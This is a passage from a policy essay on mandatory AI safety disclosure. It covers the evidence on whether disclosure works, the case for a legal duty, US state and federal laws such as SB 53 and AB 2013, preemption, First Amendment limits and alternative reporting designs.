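Evidence on health insurance supports the criticism that few people act on disclosures. Jin and Sorensen studied how retired US federal employees responded to published ratings of their health plans, and estimated that only 0.7 per cent changed plan as a result. Dranove and Jin quote figures that put the ratings' value at about $160 a year for each person who switched, but only $1.11 when averaged over everyone. If people barely react to ratings of their own insurance, very few will choose a chatbot by reading its system card.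 But this criticism applies mainly to documents for consumers. A virologist or a regulator may well read a release report, and the Massachusetts water suppliers improved even though their customers had little choice of supplier.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more optimistic about what they call "targeted transparency". They argue that disclosure works when people get simple information as they make a decision, and when companies notice and respond to their choices. Their model example is restaurant grades, but Ho and colleagues object that the evidence for it came entirely from Los Angeles, where the effect on health is now in doubt. The conditions are still sensible, and much of the other evidence fits them.

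Dranove and Jin report that General Motors employees responded to overall ratings of their health plans but not to the detailed measures behind them. An AI model's system card has hundreds of pages of detailed measures, and the closest equivalent to an overall rating is a label such as OpenAI's "High" or "Critical". A busy reader can learn from such a label that something important has changed, but not how close the model came to the next level.

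The reports do worst on comparability. A restaurant hygiene grade of A means the same thing anywhere in Los Angeles, whereas "High" is one company's term and CB-2 is another's. Using the same tests would help but would not be enough. Dranove and Jin describe research by Iezzoni in which different adjustments for patients' illnesses produced markedly different hospital rankings from the same deaths. Small samples are another problem. Kane and Staiger found that the margin of error around an American school's average score was as wide as the gap between schools at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose that one model scores 55 per cent, give or take seven points, and a rival scores 50 with the same margin. If the two were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so readers would learn very little from ranking them.

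Whether the reports are timely depends on the reader. A business deciding whether to buy a model can usually read the model card on launch day, but someone who wants to object to the release needs it earlier. Launch day is also a bad time to get attention. Della Vigna and Pollet found that when companies announce earnings on a Friday, the immediate reaction in their share price is 15 per cent smaller than on other weekdays, and the delayed reaction is 70 per cent larger. Readers may likewise be slow to notice an admission on page 180 of a model card while they are trying out the new model. European regulators see the full report earlier, because companies that sign the Code of Practice send it to them before the model goes on the market.

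The last condition is that somebody with the power to act can use the information. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release on the grounds that an honest report is alarming. Large customers can refuse to buy, although they may not care about a danger that falls on other people. A restaurant with a C hygiene grade can lose customers the same evening, but a developer that publishes a worrying biology score may lose none. The score will therefore change the developer's behaviour only if a regulator, an investor or enough of the public will penalise the developer for ignoring it.

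## The case for and against a legal duty

A developer that publishes a worrying score on a biology evaluation may lose customers to a rival that published nothing, which is one reason a careful company might want the law to require every developer to publish.

Suppose two rival companies each have an unflattering test result. If both publish, customers trust the industry more and each company gains $10 million. If only one publishes, it loses $40 million of business to the other. If neither publishes, nothing changes. Each company does better by staying silent whatever its rival does, because silence gains it $40 million instead of $10 million if the rival publishes and avoids a $40 million loss if the rival doesn't. Both therefore stay silent, although a law requiring both to publish would leave each $10 million better off.

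Buyers do not always punish candour this way. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card before it had promised anyone a report, and it did not obviously suffer. But GPT-4 was the leading model at the time, and a company trying to catch up probably risks more by being candid.

In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic asked for a law of this kind covering only the largest developers, and suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework, certify that it was following the framework, and publish a system card with every deployment. The card would summarise the tests, results and mitigations, with redactions to protect public safety or the model's security. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic pointed out that without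 a law, companies could stop publishing this information as their models became more powerful.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the proposal. It described the required framework as similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law would have required rivals to do work that Anthropic already did. It also opposed "rigid government-imposed standards", and without such standards it would have been free to choose its own tests. The revenue threshold was a fifth of the one California later adopted, which made the proposal stricter but also meant it covered more of Anthropic's smaller competitors. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since a company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs.

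### Evidence that only the companies have

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large technology companies "gatekeep" information about how their AI systems are built and operate. It supports AB 2013, a Californian law that requires developers to describe their training data. xAI, which is challenging the law, has questioned whether this information has any value to consumers.

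The case for disclosing risk evaluations is stronger than the case for disclosing training data, because usually only the company can test a version of the model without safeguards, and only the company knows which results it left out.

Legislators need this evidence too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The "trust but verify" approach, first set out in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, is meant to ease this dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the means to verify what the companies say. If a legislator reads ten release reports and finds that no company ran a controlled trial,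 that finding can help them decide which rule to write next.

So far California has done more trusting than verifying. SB 53 requires no outside audit, and Singer and colleagues write that the state still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. More evidence also won't settle anything unless somebody says in advance which findings would justify a stricter rule. Otherwise, opponents of the rule can always ask for another year of reports. (One member of the report's writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

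### Immature tests, cautious lawyers and small companies

One objection to a legal duty is that it would write today's tests into law while the science is still young. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 proposal that evaluation methods go out of date within months. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law and found that there was no agreed way to measure loss of control, AI self-improvement or even a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Definitions can also take years to settle. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials had not decided which incidents companies must report.

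A benchmark that legislators chose in January might be saturated by June, which is a good argument against a law that names particular tests. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a developer to report how many attempts it made, how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how people did on the same tasks, because a developer can report these for any test. Even with this information, readers still couldn't compare two companies that ran different tests.

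Another objection is that lawyers will make the reports shorter and blander. AB 2013, which requires a "high-level summary" of training data, provides some evidence. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, neither OpenAI's summary nor Anthropic's identifies a specific dataset. OpenAI disclosed that its data includes material that "may be protected by copyright", which tells readers little. But OpenAI had kept its training data secret since GPT-4, so the law did not cause the vagueness, though it allowed it by requiring only a high-level summary.

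Release reports have not become shorter under SB 53. Five months after the law took effect, Anthropic published a very long card for Fable 5. The greater danger is that SB 53 gives companies an incentive to write vaguer frameworks.

Compliance also costs smaller companies proportionately more. If a full set of tests and a report cost $3 million, that would be 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 15 per cent for one with $20 million. AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies, and it can apply to a business that substantially modifies someone else's model. SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds avoid most of this problem, but a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model would have few obligations under them.

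The hardest of these objections to answer concerns foreign developers. American states will struggle to enforce their laws against Chinese developers, which publish few safety results. American companies could therefore bear a burden that some of their competitors avoid. A legislature could partly address this by requiring American cloud companies that sell access to a foreign model to publish its test results, or to state that they have none. That would not cover people who run the model on their own computers. Still, the difficulty of enforcing the law against foreign developers does not justify telling the public less about American models.

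### One national rule or several state laws

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements and a single national rule. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome (AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" could stifle innovation and cause the country to lose its lead in AI. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The September accord with six developers also relied on the companies' own boards.

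The administration has also put financial pressure on the states. A December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it judged onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected.

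Defenders of the state laws reply that states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft of the federal bill would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Some Republicans also oppose overriding the states. Republican-run Texas has its own AI law, and the Senate rejected an earlier, broader proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

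State laws on release reports are hardly a patchwork, because California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and one well-written system card could probably satisfy all three. The complaint about a patchwork has more force in areas like hiring, deepfakes and privacy, where state laws differ more. A national rule on release reports would still be useful, because it would cover the other 47 states and save companies from tracking future amendments in three legislatures.

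The effect of a federal law would depend largely on how far it overrides state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would override state duties on risk transparency and audits, while Representative Trahan's planned revision would leave the stricter ones in place. A Senate draft that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released in March would override state law only where the two conflict (Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*). If Congress required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year, the original FRONTIER Act would override the Illinois rule. Trahan's revision would leave the rule in place because it is stricter, and Blackburn's draft probably would too, because a company can obey both the state and federal rules.

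The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal law can displace state rules immediately, while the federal tests and auditors meant to replace them could take years to set up. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until developers begin to meet its federal replacement.

### Whether disclosure is too weak

Other critics object that a developer can obey a disclosure law and still sell a dangerous model. OpenAI's blueprint would go beyond disclosure by requiring the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the centre could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse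 a deployment that failed its tests. Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Some of these critics fear that a disclosure law would take the place of binding limits. Legislators may think they have dealt with the problem, and a federal law could close off other remedies. The FRONTIER Act includes an emergency power to restrict a model, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. But Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says this power would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If the commerce secretary declined to act, another agency that had read the same report could not step in on those grounds.

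A regulator that grants licences needs a pass mark. If it cannot use the available tests to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, it will let dangerous models through or block safe ones. Immature tests are therefore a bigger problem for licensing than for disclosure, and several years of detailed reports might help a regulator set a sensible pass mark. Anthropic asked for disclosure in 2025 and, in 2026, for a power to block releases, so support for the weaker measure does not have to reduce support for the stronger one.

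### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, a duty to publish must also comply with the First Amendment, because requiring a company to publish something regulates its speech. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain that courts apply one of three tests, and that the choice often decides the case.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most laws they review under this test. The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson*, also applies to commercial speech. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is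 no more extensive than necessary. Outside commercial speech, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that few laws meet.

For years, courts usually reviewed factual disclosures by businesses under *Zauderer*. In 2018, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made crisis pregnancy centres give clients certain information about services. It refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Courts have since extended this reasoning to far less political subjects, rejecting cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2019, however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California,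 upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones.

The most important ruling for usage policies is the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, along with statistics on the posts they had flagged. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. Goldman explains in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that a separate duty to post terms of service stayed in force because X had not appealed against it.

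xAI filed its challenge to AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he regarded the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people to choose between AI models. He thought it "strains credulity" to suppose that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. But he chose the intermediate test over *Zauderer*, since the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning eventually, though it had not shown that it was likely to.

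xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of its case (Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the release reports that California, New York and Illinois require. It would bind federal courts in California, but judges in the other two states could disagree with it.

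Nine days before the hearing, the same court decided a climate disclosure case that may be just as important for AI. By two votes to one, the judges let California require large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. They held that the state probably could not make companies report the emissions of suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court reasoned that the risk assessments would require predictions about uncertain events and subjective judgements on a politically contested subject. The dissenting judge would also have blocked the emissions reporting that the majority allowed, and National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026)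 suggests that the disagreement could lead a larger panel or the Supreme Court to review the case.

### Scores, opinions and bans

A statement that a model scored 55 per cent on a named test, give or take seven points, is much like a company's figure for its own emissions. It reports something that happened and describes a product on sale. A court would probably apply the intermediate test and would probably uphold the duty. The score is a record of what the model did, which distinguishes it from the glyphosate warning, a claim about danger that a developer might cite to argue that the danger here is also scientifically controversial.

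Courts treat a disclosure as commercial speech largely because it informs buyers or investors. That would be awkward for California's case, because the best reason to publish a biology score is to protect people who will never buy anything from the developer. The state should therefore show that customers use the scores too, as a firm building a laboratory assistant might. It should also require no more disclosure than it needs, since a duty to publish the test tasks themselves would be harder to defend than a duty to publish the score.

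An opinion about risk, such as "the remaining risk is low", is more like the climate-risk assessments. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services pose to children. The judges applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the requirement fell "well short", as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which had filed a brief in the case. A state could answer that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest and that biological weapons divide voters less than climate policy does, but it would still have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. By that reasoning, a developer that defeats a disclosure law on free-speech grounds strengthens the argument for direct limits on its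 models.

SB 53 is probably easier to defend than the climate-risk law. It requires large developers to summarise assessments carried out under their own frameworks, so the state does not supply the questions or the vocabulary. In *X Corp.* the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, and an existing assessment is at least similar. A law that made each developer declare whether its model's risks were acceptable would be more vulnerable. That is unfortunate, because developers most often leave out their reasons for deciding that a model's evaluation scores justify its release.

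For usage policies, the legally safest duty is to publish the rules. If a state also demanded the number of accounts banned for "extremism" or "misinformation", *X Corp.* would apply almost directly. Developers would have less to object to if they could count bans under their own headings and report how many users appealed, how many won and how many cases were referred to the police. Even this requirement might not survive, since the court in *X Corp.* blocked statistics as well as descriptions of policy. But banning someone for asking a chatbot how to make a weapon is mostly a decision about whom to serve, which looks more like an ordinary commercial decision than a social network's choice of which posts to show its audience.

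### Designs between silence and full publication

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a developer either meets a reporting standard or tells readers why it has not. Britain has long applied its corporate governance code to listed companies this way, and the EU's Code of Practice does something similar when a developer uses no independent evaluator. The approach suits tests that are still immature. If the standard calls for a comparison with human experts and the developer could not recruit any, it can say so and publish the score anyway. But companies may give the same empty explanation every time. A regulator could reject any explanation, such as "not appropriate for this model", that contains no facts.

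Legal protection for honest reporting addresses the risk that plaintiffs will use a company's own warnings against it. SB 53 already excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith. Barring plaintiffs from using a published warning as evidence would go too far. If a developer reports that its filter misses 40 per cent of dangerous requests in one subject, does nothing about it, and somebody is hurt, the victim should be able to rely on that admission. A better rule would protect the developer from claims that the report was misleading, but leave it liable for releasing the model with a known fault, and withdraw the protection if it hid a contrary result. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's blueprint accepts liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour.

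Alternatively, the law could require a short core of facts and leave everything else, including the developer's reasoning, optional. The core could cover every test the company ran in each area of catastrophic risk, with the scores, margins of error and number of attempts; the threshold it had set beforehand; the safeguards running at launch; and who approved the release. This design fits the court rulings well because it asks for hardly any opinions, and requiring a complete list of tests would make it harder for companies to publish only the favorable ones. Companies might neglect whatever falls outside the core, as American nursing homes seem to have done with quality measures that the government did not publish, so legislators would have to review the required items regularly.

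The core would still omit the developer's judgement that the risk is acceptable. A regulator could ask for that judgement in confidence, along with material too dangerous to publish, and then release a summary. Confidentiality would not remove the constitutional problem, since the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked were also confidential. But it would reduce the burden on the company, particularly if the agency wrote the summary, because the company would then not have to express an opinion in public. In the climate case, the court mentioned state estimates as a less burdensome alternative to making companies report their suppliers' emissions.

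An agency that ran its own tests would depend even less on what companies are willing to write. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The agency would need enough staff to keep up with every release, because a summary published a month after launch would be too late for anyone who wanted to object.
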